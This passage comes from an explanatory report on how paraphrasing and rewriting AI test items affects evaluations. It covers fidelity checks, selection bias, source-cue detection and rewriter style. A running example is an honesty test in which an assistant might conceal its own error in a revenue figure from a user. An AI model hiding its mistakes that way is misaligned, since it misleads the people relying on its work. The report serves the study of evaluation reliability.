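where *N* is the collection of numbers in a text, counting repeats but ignoring order. If the collections differed, Gemini tried again with the same prompt until they matched.

This catches the changes of quantity that embedding similarity misses, but it does not check what each number refers to. If Ana has five apples and buys three in the original, a paraphrase in which she has three and buys five would pass. So would one that replaced "twice as many" with "half as many", because neither phrase contains a numeral. Liu and colleagues therefore had Gemini solve both versions of each problem. Its two answers agreed for 87% to 100% of the problems, depending on the language and the set. Gemini had also written the paraphrases, so it could have interpreted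 an ambiguous one as intended where another reader would not.

The paraphrases remained solvable for other models. The smallest model in the study solved 70% of the English ones without written reasoning and all of them with it. The fall to 70% overstates the effect of the new wording, because Liu and colleagues had selected problems that the model solved at least once in ten attempts without reasoning. In another ten attempts, it would probably have failed some of them even in the original wording.

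For the error-reporting dialogues, number matching would ensure that a rewrite keeps both $4.2 million and $2.4 million, but it would also accept a rewrite in which Priya introduces the wrong figure herself.

### Judge models

A judge model can assess the whole item, but only if its instructions make clear what counts as a faithful rewrite. *SPARTA* (2025), which rewords instructions for finding objects in images, reports that the usual definition of a paraphrase was too broad for a judge to apply reliably. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions, accepted only paraphrases with a score of 5, and compared the judge's decisions with human decisions.

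Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, used three different models to rewrite, check and grade. The checker assessed whether a reader who saw only the rewritten question would reach the same answer. Replacing "30 minutes" with "half an hour" was acceptable, but replacing "8 days" with "72 hours" was not. The researchers threw out the rewrites that failed.

Thakur and colleagues also repeated the experiment with other models as the rewriter, checker and grader. Their main result was the share of questions that a model answered correctly in the original wording but wrongly in at least one rewrite. This share averaged 45.9% with the first set of models, 36.2% after they changed the checker and grader, and 34.5% after they also changed the rewriter. The
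choice of checker and grader thus had a considerable effect on the size of the result, but the ranking of the tested models by fragility hardly changed. They did not compare the checker's decisions with human ones.

One of their examples suggests why that would be worthwhile. The original problem gives the thicknesses of some books and asks for the total. One model failed on a rewrite of this problem, replying that it had too little information. The part of that rewrite printed in the paper consists of questions and gives no thicknesses. If the full rewrite also omits them, the model's reply was correct and the checker should not have passed the rewrite.

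*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) combines judge models with a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one text follows from another. In a stricter version, a rewrite is kept only if every judge accepts it. This removes mistakes that only one judge makes, but not mistakes that the judges share. An inference model is also not a safe replacement for embedding similarity. The one Frias tried scored 0.831 on the first set of texts but 0.533 on a separately written set, where 0.5 is chance.

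### Human audit

People can check a sample of the rewrites that the automatic checks have accepted. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, five annotators examined about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic decision more than 92% of the time on every dataset. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports agreement of 96.9% to 98.0% on 1,072 pairs. The two papers give identical numbers of pairs for the three datasets they share, so they probably use the same annotation and should not count as independent evidence.

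At 97% agreement, the annotators would consider about six of 200 accepted items faulty. That is tolerable if the faults are scattered, but less so if they all make the assistant's task easier. The figure also doesn't measure how often two people would agree with each other, or how many good rewrites the automatic check rejected.

The result of a meaning check also depends on what annotators are asked. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes paraphrases of instructions for grading text, with an average embedding similarity of 0.93. Three annotators rated how far each pair of instructions called for the same task, giving an average of 76 out of 100. The two scales are not directly comparable, and the researchers consider 76 a high rating. Still, the annotators evidently saw some differences in the task, which a similarity of 0.93 would not suggest.

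### Why tests of dispositions are easy to damage

When a rewrite damages a mathematics problem, the answer often changes, which helps reveal the damage. The error-reporting test lacks this check because the right behaviour is always to report the error. A rewrite can make the error much easier or harder to report without changing the topic or the figures.

Priya's thanks and her deadline give the assistant a reason to keep quiet about its error, since admitting it would spoil her relief and take up her time. A rewriter that prefers neutral prose might produce "When you have time, please suggest a headline and a chart." Without the thanks and the deadline, the assistant has less reason to keep quiet, so even one with only a slight tendency to report errors could look thoroughly honest.

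If a rewrite changes who made a mistake, the test measures a different disposition. Suppose the rewritten item says that Priya wrote $2.4 million in her own notes and the assistant repeated it. Pointing out the mismatch now means correcting her, and an assistant might readily do that but conceal its own mistakes, or admit its own mistakes but hesitate to correct a user. Vague wording such as "the summary we put together" causes a similar problem because it obscures who was responsible.

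Rewriters can also add hints. Changing Priya's request to "Could you look over the slide and suggest a headline?" invites the assistant to review the work, though the wording sounds natural. A rewriter that condenses the dialogue might place the two revenue figures in neighbouring sentences, where the mismatch is hard to miss.

A checker that tests only whether the right answer has changed would accept all of these. The persona rewrites of Thakur and colleagues set the books problem in an artist's studio, which is harmless because the total thickness stays the same. Making Priya an intern rather than a senior analyst would also leave the right behaviour the same, but it could affect how freely the assistant admits a mistake.

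The judge therefore needs specific questions: who made the mistake, where the assistant can see the correct figure, whether anybody has asked for a check, what downside an admission would have, and whether it can still prevent harm. If the judge answers these for the original and the rewrite separately, without seeing the other version, the developer can compare the answers. This will catch a changed speaker more reliably than a slightly weaker temptation, because temptation is a matter of degree.

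### Rewriting in BELLS-O

*BELLS-O* describes a rewriting pipeline aimed at a particular source cue. Waibl and colleagues collected 1,400 prompts, including 1,100 harmful requests that a filter should catch. They wrote some of these themselves, took others from published datasets, and had an uncensored Mistral model generate 380. In the first trial, another Mistral model, used as a filter, caught about 97% of the harmful prompts and beat its competitors by a wide margin. The researchers suspected that it was responding to the style of a related model, so they rewrote the 380 generated prompts.

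They built the rewriter much like the second half of STRAP. They had the Mistral generator paraphrase each of about 7,000 human-written prompts in three ways, making it simpler, more formal or different in structure. They then trained a model from another family to recover the human prompt from the paraphrase. Given a prompt the generator had invented, this model should produce something closer to what a person would have written.

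Waibl and colleagues selected training pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity between 0.65 and 0.95. The lower limit excluded paraphrases that had strayed too far from the original, and the upper limit excluded near-copies, which would have taught the rewriter to change nothing. They did not apply these limits to the finished test prompts. Two of the researchers approved every prompt as clearly harmful and in the right category, which made the prompts usable but did not ensure that they kept the original meaning.

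The rewriter's output stopped at the end of its first sentence. In the paper's example, the original states a harmful intention in one sentence and asks a question in the next, while the rewrite is a single question that conveys the intention by euphemism. For a companion set of model responses, the researchers used a different rewriter, which sometimes changed the meaning and tended to delete hedges such as "might". They accepted these changes because the responses remained harmful. Deleting hedges would be a serious fault in an honesty test, because an assistant that said "I think it's $2.4 million" has less to retract than one that stated the figure as fact.

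After the rewriting, the share of harmful prompts that the suspected filter caught fell three points to about 94%, while the other filters' scores hardly changed. If the rewritten prompts had become harder, the other filters should have done worse too. Only 380 of the 1,100 harmful prompts had changed, so the three-point fall overall implies a fall of roughly nine points on those.

Waibl and colleagues then compared each filter's results by prompt origin. The table gives the share of harmful prompts caught by six of the 24 filters.

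| Filter | Written by people or taken from datasets | Generated, then rewritten | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.8% | 77.4% | +19.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 81.9% | +12.2 |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 70.6% | 80.6% | +9.9 |
| Ministral 3B (the suspected filter) | 91.2% | 96.1% | +4.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.2% | 92.3% | −1.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.8% | 51.8% | −15.0 |

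Twenty of the 24 filters did better on the generated prompts, with a median difference of 2.8 points. For filters based on Mistral models, the difference ranged from 1.2 to 4.9 points, so these filters no longer had an obvious advantage as a group. But each difference is uncertain by three to six points, which is enough to hide a small advantage. The comparison also can't separate the effects of style and content, because the generated prompts may describe more blatant requests. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not distinguish removing a source cue from weakening it.

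The two Claude models show the largest differences. Claude Haiku 4.5 helped build the test by choosing the best 40 generated prompts in each category and rejecting vague or trivial ones, and it may have favoured prompts that Claude models recognise easily. The researchers cannot rule this out, but it is not the only possible explanation, since omni-moderation also did much better on the generated prompts and took no part in the selection.

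### How discarding changes the test

Discarding failed rewrites also selects for items that are easier to rewrite. The loss may be tiny. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the rewriter refused 31 of 53,966 questions (about 0.06%), typically because of explicit content. A test made up of sensitive requests could lose far more.

Suppose that 120 of the developer's 200 dialogues contain a simple misread figure and 80 contain a subtler error, such as a wrong assumption made several steps earlier. The assistant reported all 120 simple errors and 64 of the subtle ones, for the original score of 184 out of 200, or 92%. Subtle errors depend on many details, so their rewrites fail the fidelity check more often. If 108 simple dialogues and 20 subtle ones pass the check, and the assistant behaves exactly as before, it will report 124 of the 128 errors, or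 96.9%. The score rises by almost five points even though the assistant and the difficulty of each item are unchanged.

In general, let *k* be an item's chance of surviving and *s* the assistant's chance of reporting the error in it. The expected change in the score due to selection is about

$$\frac{E[ks]}{E[k]}-E[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(k,s)}{E[k]}.$$

The score rises if the assistant does better on the kept items than on the discarded ones, and falls if it does worse. The effect is larger when a smaller share of the items is kept.

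Repairing failures by trying again, as Liu and colleagues did, keeps the difficult items but lets more damaged ones through. Let *g* be the chance that an attempted rewrite is faithful, *a* the chance that the check accepts a faithful rewrite, and *b* the chance that it accepts a damaged one. The share of damaged rewrites among those accepted is

$$\frac{(1-g)\,b}{(1-g)\,b+g\,a}.$$

Suppose a check accepts 95% of faithful rewrites and 5% of damaged ones. If an item is easy to rewrite and nine in ten attempts are faithful, fewer than 1% of the accepted rewrites are damaged, but if it is hard and only one in ten is faithful, 32% are damaged. Limiting the number of attempts and passing items that still have no accepted rewrite to a person would avoid much of this damage.

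A strict similarity threshold also affects wording, because it favours rewrites that changed little and so retain more of the generator's style. In the STRAP paper, a paraphraser trained without filtering for varied wording showed a similar trade-off. It copied more of its input, and the original style classifier could still identify the style of 51.5% of the paraphrased sentences, compared with 42.5% for the main version. Any other rule for choosing among several rewrites, such as consulting a probe (a classifier that reads a model's internal activity), also favours some kinds of rewrite over others.

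Comparisons between items can be distorted when more rewrites survive for some items than for others. In the experiment by Thakur and colleagues, between 3 and 92 rewrites survived for each question, with an average of 20.2. A question counted as fragile if any of its rewrites changed the outcome, so questions with more surviving rewrites had more chances to be counted as fragile.

The developer should therefore keep every original, every attempt and the reason for each rejection. Waibl and colleagues did not record most of their rejection counts, so the effect of their filtering is hard to estimate. With full records, the developer can compare the 128 surviving rewrites with their originals. The assistant scored 96.9% on both, so the apparent gain of five points disappears. The assistant scored 83.3% on the originals of the 72 lost dialogues, so the fidelity check removed mostly the harder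 part of the test.

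## What source information survives rewriting

A rewritten item can pass every fidelity check and still read like the generator's work, so developers also need to measure how much the text reveals about its origin. A source classifier can do this, but its accuracy means little without a suitable baseline and suitable training texts.

### Measuring source cues

Researchers train a source classifier on some texts from several sources and test it on the rest, preferably using answers to the same prompts. The baseline is chance accuracy, the score the classifier would get if its guesses had nothing to do with the texts. When *K* sources supply equal numbers of texts, chance accuracy is 1/*K*, which is 50% for two sources, 20% for five and about 14% for seven. Scores on small tests also vary by luck. On 200 texts from two sources, random guesses score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time.

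The texts themselves limit how well any classifier can do. If $P_k(x)$ is the probability that source *k* produces text *x*, the best strategy is to name the source with the highest probability for each text. Its accuracy is

$$A^*=\frac{1}{K}\sum_x \max_k P_k(x).$$

$A^*$ equals 1/*K* only if all the sources write alike. A rewriter that treats every source the same way can lower $A^*$ but can't raise it, because the rewritten text depends on the source only through the original. Real classifiers fall short of $A^*$ by an unknown amount. High accuracy on new texts therefore shows that source cues are present, but a classifier with low accuracy may simply have missed them.

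### Paraphrases, translations and summaries

Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models wrote a response, using 10,000 responses from each model, and it reached 97.1% accuracy. They then had GPT-4o mini rewrite the responses in three ways and trained a new classifier on each kind of rewrite. Accuracy was 91.4% on paraphrases, 91.8% on Chinese translations and 58.1% on one-paragraph summaries.

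A Chinese translation contains almost none of the original English words, so Sun and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a response carries part of the signal about its source. Responses from different models do differ in content. When asked how to cope with loneliness, ChatGPT explained 11 suggestions in a sentence or two each, while Claude listed short tips under seven headings.

The rewrites preserved formatting as well as meaning. In the paper's example of a paraphrase, the 11 suggestions are still a numbered list, in the same order, each with its own short heading. When the researchers kept only the formatting marks and replaced all the text with a placeholder, a classifier still identified which chat model had written 73.1% of the responses.

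Base models, which have not been fine-tuned as assistants, mostly write plain text. For four base models, paraphrasing lowered the classifier's accuracy from 87.3% to 71.7%, a larger drop than for the chat models. This may be because formatting helped preserve source information when the chat models' text was paraphrased.

The summaries are better evidence about content because each one is a single paragraph. Accuracy on them is 58.1%, nearly three times chance, even though summarizing also removes some content. But the summaries also keep some of the original wording. For example, ChatGPT's answer on loneliness opens by calling the problem challenging and promising several strategies, and the summary opens with a shorter version of the same sentence.

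### Why the classifier needs retraining

In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) found a much larger effect of rewriting. Seven models wrote short texts about financial risk from prompts of the same form, so guessing which model wrote a text would be right about 14% of the time. Armstrong trained two classifiers on the original texts. One used counts of words and word pairs, giving less weight to those common across all the texts, and the other was a small neural language model.

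Armstrong then had the generated texts rewritten in four ways: round-trip translation, paraphrase by a model from a different family, a generic rewrite, and style transfer. For the generic rewrite, Armstrong instructed the rewriter to make the source harder to detect but gave it no access to the classifiers. For style transfer, the rewriter had to imitate the risk sections of companies' annual reports. The table shows how often each classifier identified the right generator.

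| Text | Word-count classifier | Neural classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Round-trip translation | 96.7% | 78.7% |
| Paraphrase | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| Generic rewrite | 46.9% | 48.9% |
| Style transfer | 29.0% | 9.4% |

The neural classifier's score of 9.4% suggests that the texts rewritten by style transfer still differed by source and that the classifier was misreading the differences. If its answers had nothing to do with the source, it would average about 14% over the seven generators, and its score is clearly below that. The low score is therefore not good evidence that style transfer removes most of the source cues.

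A further test, in which a classifier did not have to choose a single source, supports this. After paraphrasing, it almost never chose one, and it chose a single wrong source for only 0.3% of the texts. After style transfer, it chose a single wrong source for 40.8%.

Both classifiers had learned from original texts only. Suppose one generator writes "furthermore" where another writes "moreover", and the rewriter changes these to "also" and "besides". A classifier trained on the originals relies on two words that no longer appear, so it does no better than chance. A classifier trained on rewritten texts can learn the new pair and do as well as before, because the two generators' texts still differ in the same place.

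Armstrong tested for this with a classifier that counts short sequences of characters. The table compares three versions of the classifier: one trained only on original texts, one trained on texts that included the type of rewrite used in the test, and one trained on texts that included only the other three types.

| Rewrite in the test | Originals only | Same type included | Other three types included |
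|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip translation | 96.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrase | 51.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Generic rewrite | 44.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Style transfer | 49.0% | 99.3% | 83.4% |

The paper doesn't name the task behind these figures, but it is evidently identifying which model wrote a text. The classifier trained on originals fails on the same kinds of rewrite as the classifiers in the first table, whereas telling generated text from human text remained almost perfect. On this evidence, rewriting removed hardly any of the information about which model was the source. The fall to 29.0% came from testing a classifier on unfamiliar text.

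The STRAP researchers saw a smaller recovery of the same kind when they retrained their style classifier on paraphrased sentences. A developer should retrain the source classifier on rewritten items before concluding that any cue has been removed. If the retrained classifier still does well, cues remain. Its failure would be some evidence of removal, although a stronger classifier might still find cues.

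The figures above 99% may be too high. Armstrong specifies only that the paraphrasing model came from a different family than the generator, so text from different generators may have been paraphrased by different models. A retrained classifier could then identify the generator partly by recognising the paraphrasing model.

The paper also doesn't report whether all versions of a passage were kept together in either the training set or the test set. If they weren't, the classifier could match a rewritten passage to its original by topic. Using one rewriter for every source and splitting the data by item would prevent both problems.

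### Comparing generated and human text

In the error-reporting test, the developer wants to know how the assistant will behave on text that people write, so the important comparison is between the generator's text and human text. Armstrong found that a classifier could still tell the two apart after every rewrite. The chance that it ranked a random generated text as more machine-like than a random human one stayed above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

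However, the human texts were a poor match for the generated ones. They were paragraphs from the risk sections of annual reports filed in 2019 or earlier, while the generated texts were summaries. Both sets covered the same subject and had similar lengths, but a paragraph from the middle of a long report differs from a self-contained summary no matter who writes them. A classifier could separate the two sets by recognising summaries. Armstrong acknowledges this and limits the result to that comparison.

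Only the generated texts went through the rewriter, so anything it added also marked a text as generated. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), which tests a way of attributing text to models through their internal activity, suggests how much this can matter. The method was less accurate when both the human and the model-written texts were paraphrased than when only one side was.

Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025), in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, made a fairer comparison. They had language models extract the research problem from each of 846 computer science papers published before ChatGPT, then separately prompted models to propose a solution to the same problem. They compared these proposals with the human ideas in the papers. A model summarized both ideas in three paragraphs, and models then rewrote them in four further stages, with the same model handling both ideas at each stage.

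The rewrites came in four styles: a general paraphrase, an explanation for non-experts, a very brief summary and a detailed technical account. Shahriar and colleagues trained new classifiers at every stage and kept all versions of a problem on the same side of the train-test split. Their best classifier had an F1 score of 92.3 on the first summaries, then 83.4, 70.9, 65.1 and 63.2 at the four later stages. F1 balances false positives and false negatives, and random guesses would score about 50 here. Training on all five stages together raised the final-stage score only to 64.9.

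The classifiers had seen text from each stage, so unfamiliarity can't explain this decline. Repeatedly rewriting both the human and model ideas removed most of the detectable difference between them, but it probably also removed a good deal of content. The prompts specified the main idea only, and a very brief summary loses details that no later stage can faithfully restore. One of the researchers checked 1% of the versions by hand.

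Shahriar and colleagues conclude that their classifiers relied on surface features rather than the ideas. But rewriting the ideas also removed content, so the ideas may have been distinguishable before the rewriting. In one of the paper's examples, the human idea is a named, finished dataset built from competition programs and their tests. The model's idea for the same problem is a plan to collect code from public repositories and consult experts. A one-sentence summary might lose that difference, which a faithful paraphrase would preserve.

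The developer of the error-reporting test can't use five stages of this kind, because they would erase the two revenue figures, or the fact that the assistant wrote the wrong one, long before they erased signs of the plots the generator tends to produce.

### Removing cues in layers

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) removed cues in layers to find out which ones survive. They gave 799 prompts, mostly open-ended, to eight models from different companies or families, so chance accuracy was 12.5%. They first cut 15 words from each end of responses longer than 50 words. They then also removed formatting, and finally capitalization, punctuation, symbols and emojis.

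Separately, GPT-4o mini paraphrased either about a third of each response's sentences or the whole response. The researchers also applied all the stripping steps to the paraphrases. They recomputed the classifier's features for every version and apparently trained a separate classifier on each, keeping all responses to a prompt on the same side of the train-test split.

The table shows accuracy with three groups of features and with all features combined, which also include some statistics on vocabulary and grammar. The first group consists of counts of headings, commas, words and the like. The second records which words and character sequences appear. The third is an embedding of the whole response.

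| Version of the response | Layout, length and punctuation | Words and characters | Embedding | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| Cropped | 48.8% | 76.3% | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Formatting also removed | 41.9% | 72.5% | 56.2% | 71.9% |
| Capitals and punctuation also removed | 25.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 67.0% |
| One third paraphrased | 50.9% | 74.4% | 63.7% | 77.9% |
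| Fully paraphrased | 48.1% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 71.9% |
| One third paraphrased, then stripped | 24.5% | 61.0% | 47.5% | 61.5% |
| Fully paraphrased, then stripped | 23.1% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 55.9% |

Stripping and paraphrasing remove largely different cues. Full paraphrasing barely affected layout and punctuation counts, because the prompt told the rewriter to keep the paragraph and list structure and roughly the same length. Stripping halved the usefulness of those counts but did not change any words in the middle of the response. Using both reduced overall accuracy by about 26 points, compared with 14 for stripping alone and 10 for paraphrasing alone.

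After both paraphrasing and style normalization, the classifier still identified more than half the responses, over four times the chance rate. It isn't clear how much of this accuracy comes from content. The embedding is supposed to represent meaning, but its accuracy fell when the researchers removed only formatting and punctuation, so it evidently represents form too. Word choice can also reflect content, as when models put lighthouses in their stories.

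These percentages are not directly comparable with the 91.4% that Sun and colleagues reported after paraphrasing. Before any rewriting, the figures were already 97.1% for Sun and colleagues and 81.4% for Modarres and colleagues, who had more models to tell apart, only about 640 training responses from each, and a simpler classifier. A low figure in a small study may therefore result as much from the classifier as from the text.

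One of their diagnostic experiments shows how easily a classifier can overlook cues. For each prompt, they averaged the embeddings of the eight models' responses and subtracted the average from each:

$$e'_m=e_m-\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}e_j.$$

This removes what the responses have in common, mainly the topic, and leaves what distinguishes each model's response from the others. On 200 prompts that the classifier had not trained on, accuracy with embeddings rose from 50.5% to 74.9%, so the embeddings already contained information about the source that differences in topic had hidden. The method needs all eight models' responses to the same prompt, so it can't identify the source of a single text.

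On the same 200 prompts, models were harder to tell apart when the prompt largely determined what they said. With all features combined, and before the responses were rewritten, accuracy was 95.3% on arguments and advice, 87.8% on creative writing and 84.7% on explanations. It fell to 35.9% when the prompt asked the models to rewrite a given passage, and to 39.4% when they had to combine four supplied notes. This suggests that a developer could reduce content cues by giving the generator detailed outlines written by people, instead of letting it invent each situation.

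But the averages hide large differences between models. On the task of combining notes, the classifier recognised all of Claude Haiku 4.5's responses and 90% of Llama 4 Maverick's, but only 12.5% of Gemma 4's, the rate expected by chance. An outline might therefore remove far more source cues from some models' text than from others'.

Longer passages retain more information about their source. After full paraphrasing and stripping, the source of responses of at least 400 words could be identified with about 50% accuracy from the full response, about 27% from 50 words at the end, and about 22% from 50 words at the beginning or middle. Checking single messages from the error-reporting dialogues for source cues would therefore understate the cues in the whole dialogue, which is what the assistant reads.

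### Detectable cues and used cues

A source classifier is trained to find differences between sources, but the assistant isn't, so the classifier may succeed by using a cue that doesn't affect whether the assistant reports an error.

*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) studies this problem in natural language inference, where a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. In a well-known dataset, the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses left so many cues that a model could label 70% of the test examples correctly from the hypothesis alone. A model that was also given the premise reached 91%, but it might have been using the same cues.

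The researchers chose examples that cue-based classifiers had labelled correctly and edited the premises by hand so that the correct label changed, leaving the hypotheses and their cues the same. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would be wrong every time, but the model with access to both parts was right on about 73% of 300 edited examples. It had learned to use the premise, though not consistently. When the edit changed the label from "neither" to "follows", it was right only 42% of the time. A follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), covered more tasks and found that some models rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

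Finding a cue inside the tested model doesn't show that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models for natural language inference on examples whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe to read the tense of new sentences from the models' internal representations. The probe was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well on models whose training examples had varied in tense. Much of the tense information came from the word representations that the models started with. When these were random instead, the probe's accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%.

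The error-reporting assistant has probably learned its generator's style. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a base model on responses by Llama and another on responses by Gemma. A classifier could then tell the two copies' own responses apart with 98.9% accuracy. But the assistant may still report errors in dialogues of any style.

The retrained classifier may also have an advantage over the assistant. If the developer rewrites only the test, the assistant has learned from the original dialogues, not rewritten ones. In the earlier example, it would have learned that "furthermore" is a cue, but not that the rewriter replaces it with "also". The classifier trained on originals is therefore a closer analogy to the assistant, while the retrained one shows what source information can still be learned from the rewritten text. The analogy is loose, because a large language model may recognise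 a disguised pattern that a word-count classifier misses.

What detection can provide is an upper limit on the effect of the cues. Suppose the developer rewrites both the generator's dialogues and comparable human-written ones, and the best possible classifier tells them apart with accuracy $A^*$. Let $r_G$ and $r_H$ be the assistant's rates of reporting errors on the two sets. Then

$$|r_G-r_H|\le 2A^*-1.$$

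If $A^*$ is 55%, the two rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points, because the two sets are too alike to produce a larger difference. If it is 90%, they can differ by anywhere from 0 to 80 points. Real classifiers can only underestimate $A^*$, so a limit calculated from their accuracy may be too low. Only changing a particular cue, as Murray and colleagues did with LaTeX, can show whether the assistant uses it.

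## What model rewriters and human editors add

A rewriter replaces the wording it removes with its own, and that new wording can identify the rewriter. In *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) studied how this affects attribution.

The researchers used texts by seven authors, counting people as one author and six language models of the time as the others. The models had continued the first 30 words of human-written news articles, reviews, scientific abstracts and other texts, so all seven authors wrote on the same subjects. The researchers trained a classifier on half the texts to identify the author, then had a rewriter paraphrase the other half and then paraphrase its own output twice more. Two of the rewriters, ChatGPT and PaLM 2, were also among the seven authors. The other two, Dipper and Pegasus, were built only for paraphrasing.

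The table gives the classifier's F1 score when the correct answer was the original author. Random guesses would score about 0.14.

| Rewriter | Original text | First paraphrase | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Dipper | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Pegasus | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The classifier was trained only on original texts, so its low scores don't show that paraphrasing erased the source cues. It usually attributed ChatGPT's paraphrases to ChatGPT and PaLM 2's to PaLM 2. ChatGPT's first paraphrase lowered the score by an average of 6.9% when Tripto and colleagues counted the rewriter as the correct answer, and by 57.1% when they counted the original author. Mistakes on Dipper's paraphrases were spread more evenly across the seven authors, but Dipper wasn't one of the classifier's possible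 labels, so this doesn't show that Dipper lacks a recognisable style.

Paraphrasing changed some kinds of text more than others. In a separate test, a detector of machine text classified texts that ChatGPT had paraphrased. On news articles, it scored 0.83 when paraphrased human articles counted as human and 0.60 when they counted as machine text. On informal explanations from Reddit, the scores were 0.51 and 0.88, respectively. The detector therefore classified most of the paraphrased human news as human, but most of the paraphrased human Reddit posts as machine text. Real users' hurried messages to an assistant are more like the Reddit posts, so a rewriter may well change human-written test items more than generated ones.

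### Less variety and a different apparent author

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, measured how rewriting by language models affects the variety in a collection of texts. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts, all written before the release of ChatGPT. The instructions were neutral, such as to rephrase the text or to correct its syntax and grammar. The researchers scored the complexity of each text's writing and compared the variance of the scores before and after rewriting.

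Those two instructions, three models and two collections make 12 comparisons. The variance fell by between 16% and 51% in 11 of them, and ten of those falls were statistically significant. In the other, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose by 23%. In a test of an assistant, such a loss of variety means that fewer kinds of user are represented. The developer may start with messages from some users who ramble and others who type three words at a time, and end up with 200 items that all seem to come from the same articulate person.

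Sourati and colleagues also report that the rewrites kept their core content, citing embedding similarities above 0.95 for 87% of the pairs of originals and rewrites. This is weak evidence, since Frias found a reversed medical instruction that scored 0.96.

In a second experiment, the researchers used texts by people whose age, politics, personality, empathy or moral values were known from other sources, such as questionnaires. They trained classifiers to predict these traits from the original texts, then applied them to the rewritten versions. For moral values, the average F1 score fell from 64.0 to 57.8, where guessing would score 52.1, so the classifiers lost about half of their advantage over guessing. For age, they lost nearly all of it.

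The new mistakes mostly went in one direction. After rewriting, the classifiers more often predicted that an author had strong moral concerns (d = 0.61), was older (d = 1.09), was a Democrat rather than a Republican (d = 1.35), and was less empathic (d = 0.35). The value *d* is a difference between averages divided by a standard deviation, and values above 0.8 conventionally count as large. The paper's figures count training runs of the classifiers rather than individual texts, so these values probably describe how consistently the predictions shifted, not how different a typical rewritten text looks.

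A prediction of stronger moral concern means that the rewritten text contains more of the features that accompany moral concern in ordinary human writing, not that it argues for stricter morals. An assistant might make the same association, since it has also learned from a great deal of ordinary writing.

### Model revisions compared with human ones

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, compared how models and people revised the same drafts. The drafts came from 86 students who wrote essays about self-driving cars in 2021, received comments from an expert and revised their work. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from general revision to correcting only the grammar.

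The students' revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. When asked for general revisions, they used 37% to 54% more positive words, 24% to 38% more negative words and 17% to 53% more words associated with trust. As measured by embeddings, the students' changes in meaning were small and went in many directions, while the models' were larger and all went in much the same direction.

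Abdulhai and colleagues report that the models often changed the students' intended conclusions, even when told to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar. In one example, a student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, told to correct the grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and deleted "perhaps". The conclusion in the revised sentence is still that America isn't ready, but the stated reason now supports the opposite view.

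The students were revising their own essays, so they knew what they meant and had a reason to preserve it. The models also had the expert's suggestions for improvement, which would encourage larger changes than an instruction to paraphrase faithfully. The percentages therefore probably overstate how much a carefully instructed rewriter would change a test item. Losing pronouns is still a particular risk for the error-reporting dialogues, since it could turn "the figure I gave you" into "the figure in the summary" and hide who made the error.

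Other research disagrees about what model editing does. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, had three open-weights models edit 1,000 human-written documents with 31 different prompts, and analysed 273,420 of the results. For each feature of style *x*, they computed

$$d=\frac{\text{mean}(x_{\text{edited}}-x_{\text{human}})}{\text{standard deviation}(x_{\text{edited}}-x_{\text{human}})}.$$

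The largest effect was a drop in lexical density, the proportion of words that carry content, such as nouns and adjectives, rather than grammar (*d* = −3.10). Here *d* is the average change divided by the spread of the changes, which makes it a measure of consistency, so lexical density fell in nearly every document, though not necessarily by much.

A fall in lexical density is hard to reconcile with the essays in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, where models added nouns and adjectives and removed pronouns, though the two groups used different models, texts and instructions. Results varied even within the experiment by Shan and colleagues, where GPT-OSS 120B raised a measure of the evenness of word use that the other two models lowered. A developer therefore has to measure what the chosen rewriter adds on a sample of the actual test items.

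### Moral language in a test of moral behaviour

A test of error reporting is meant to find out whether the assistant acts on a moral demand that nobody has pointed out. A rewriter might change Priya's "Before I send it to the board at 5 p.m." to "Before I share these figures at 5 p.m. with the board, who place their trust in them". The facts and the deadline are the same, and Priya still hasn't asked for a check. But the rewriter has now pointed out that people will rely on the figures, which might prompt an assistant with only a weak tendency to report errors to report this one.

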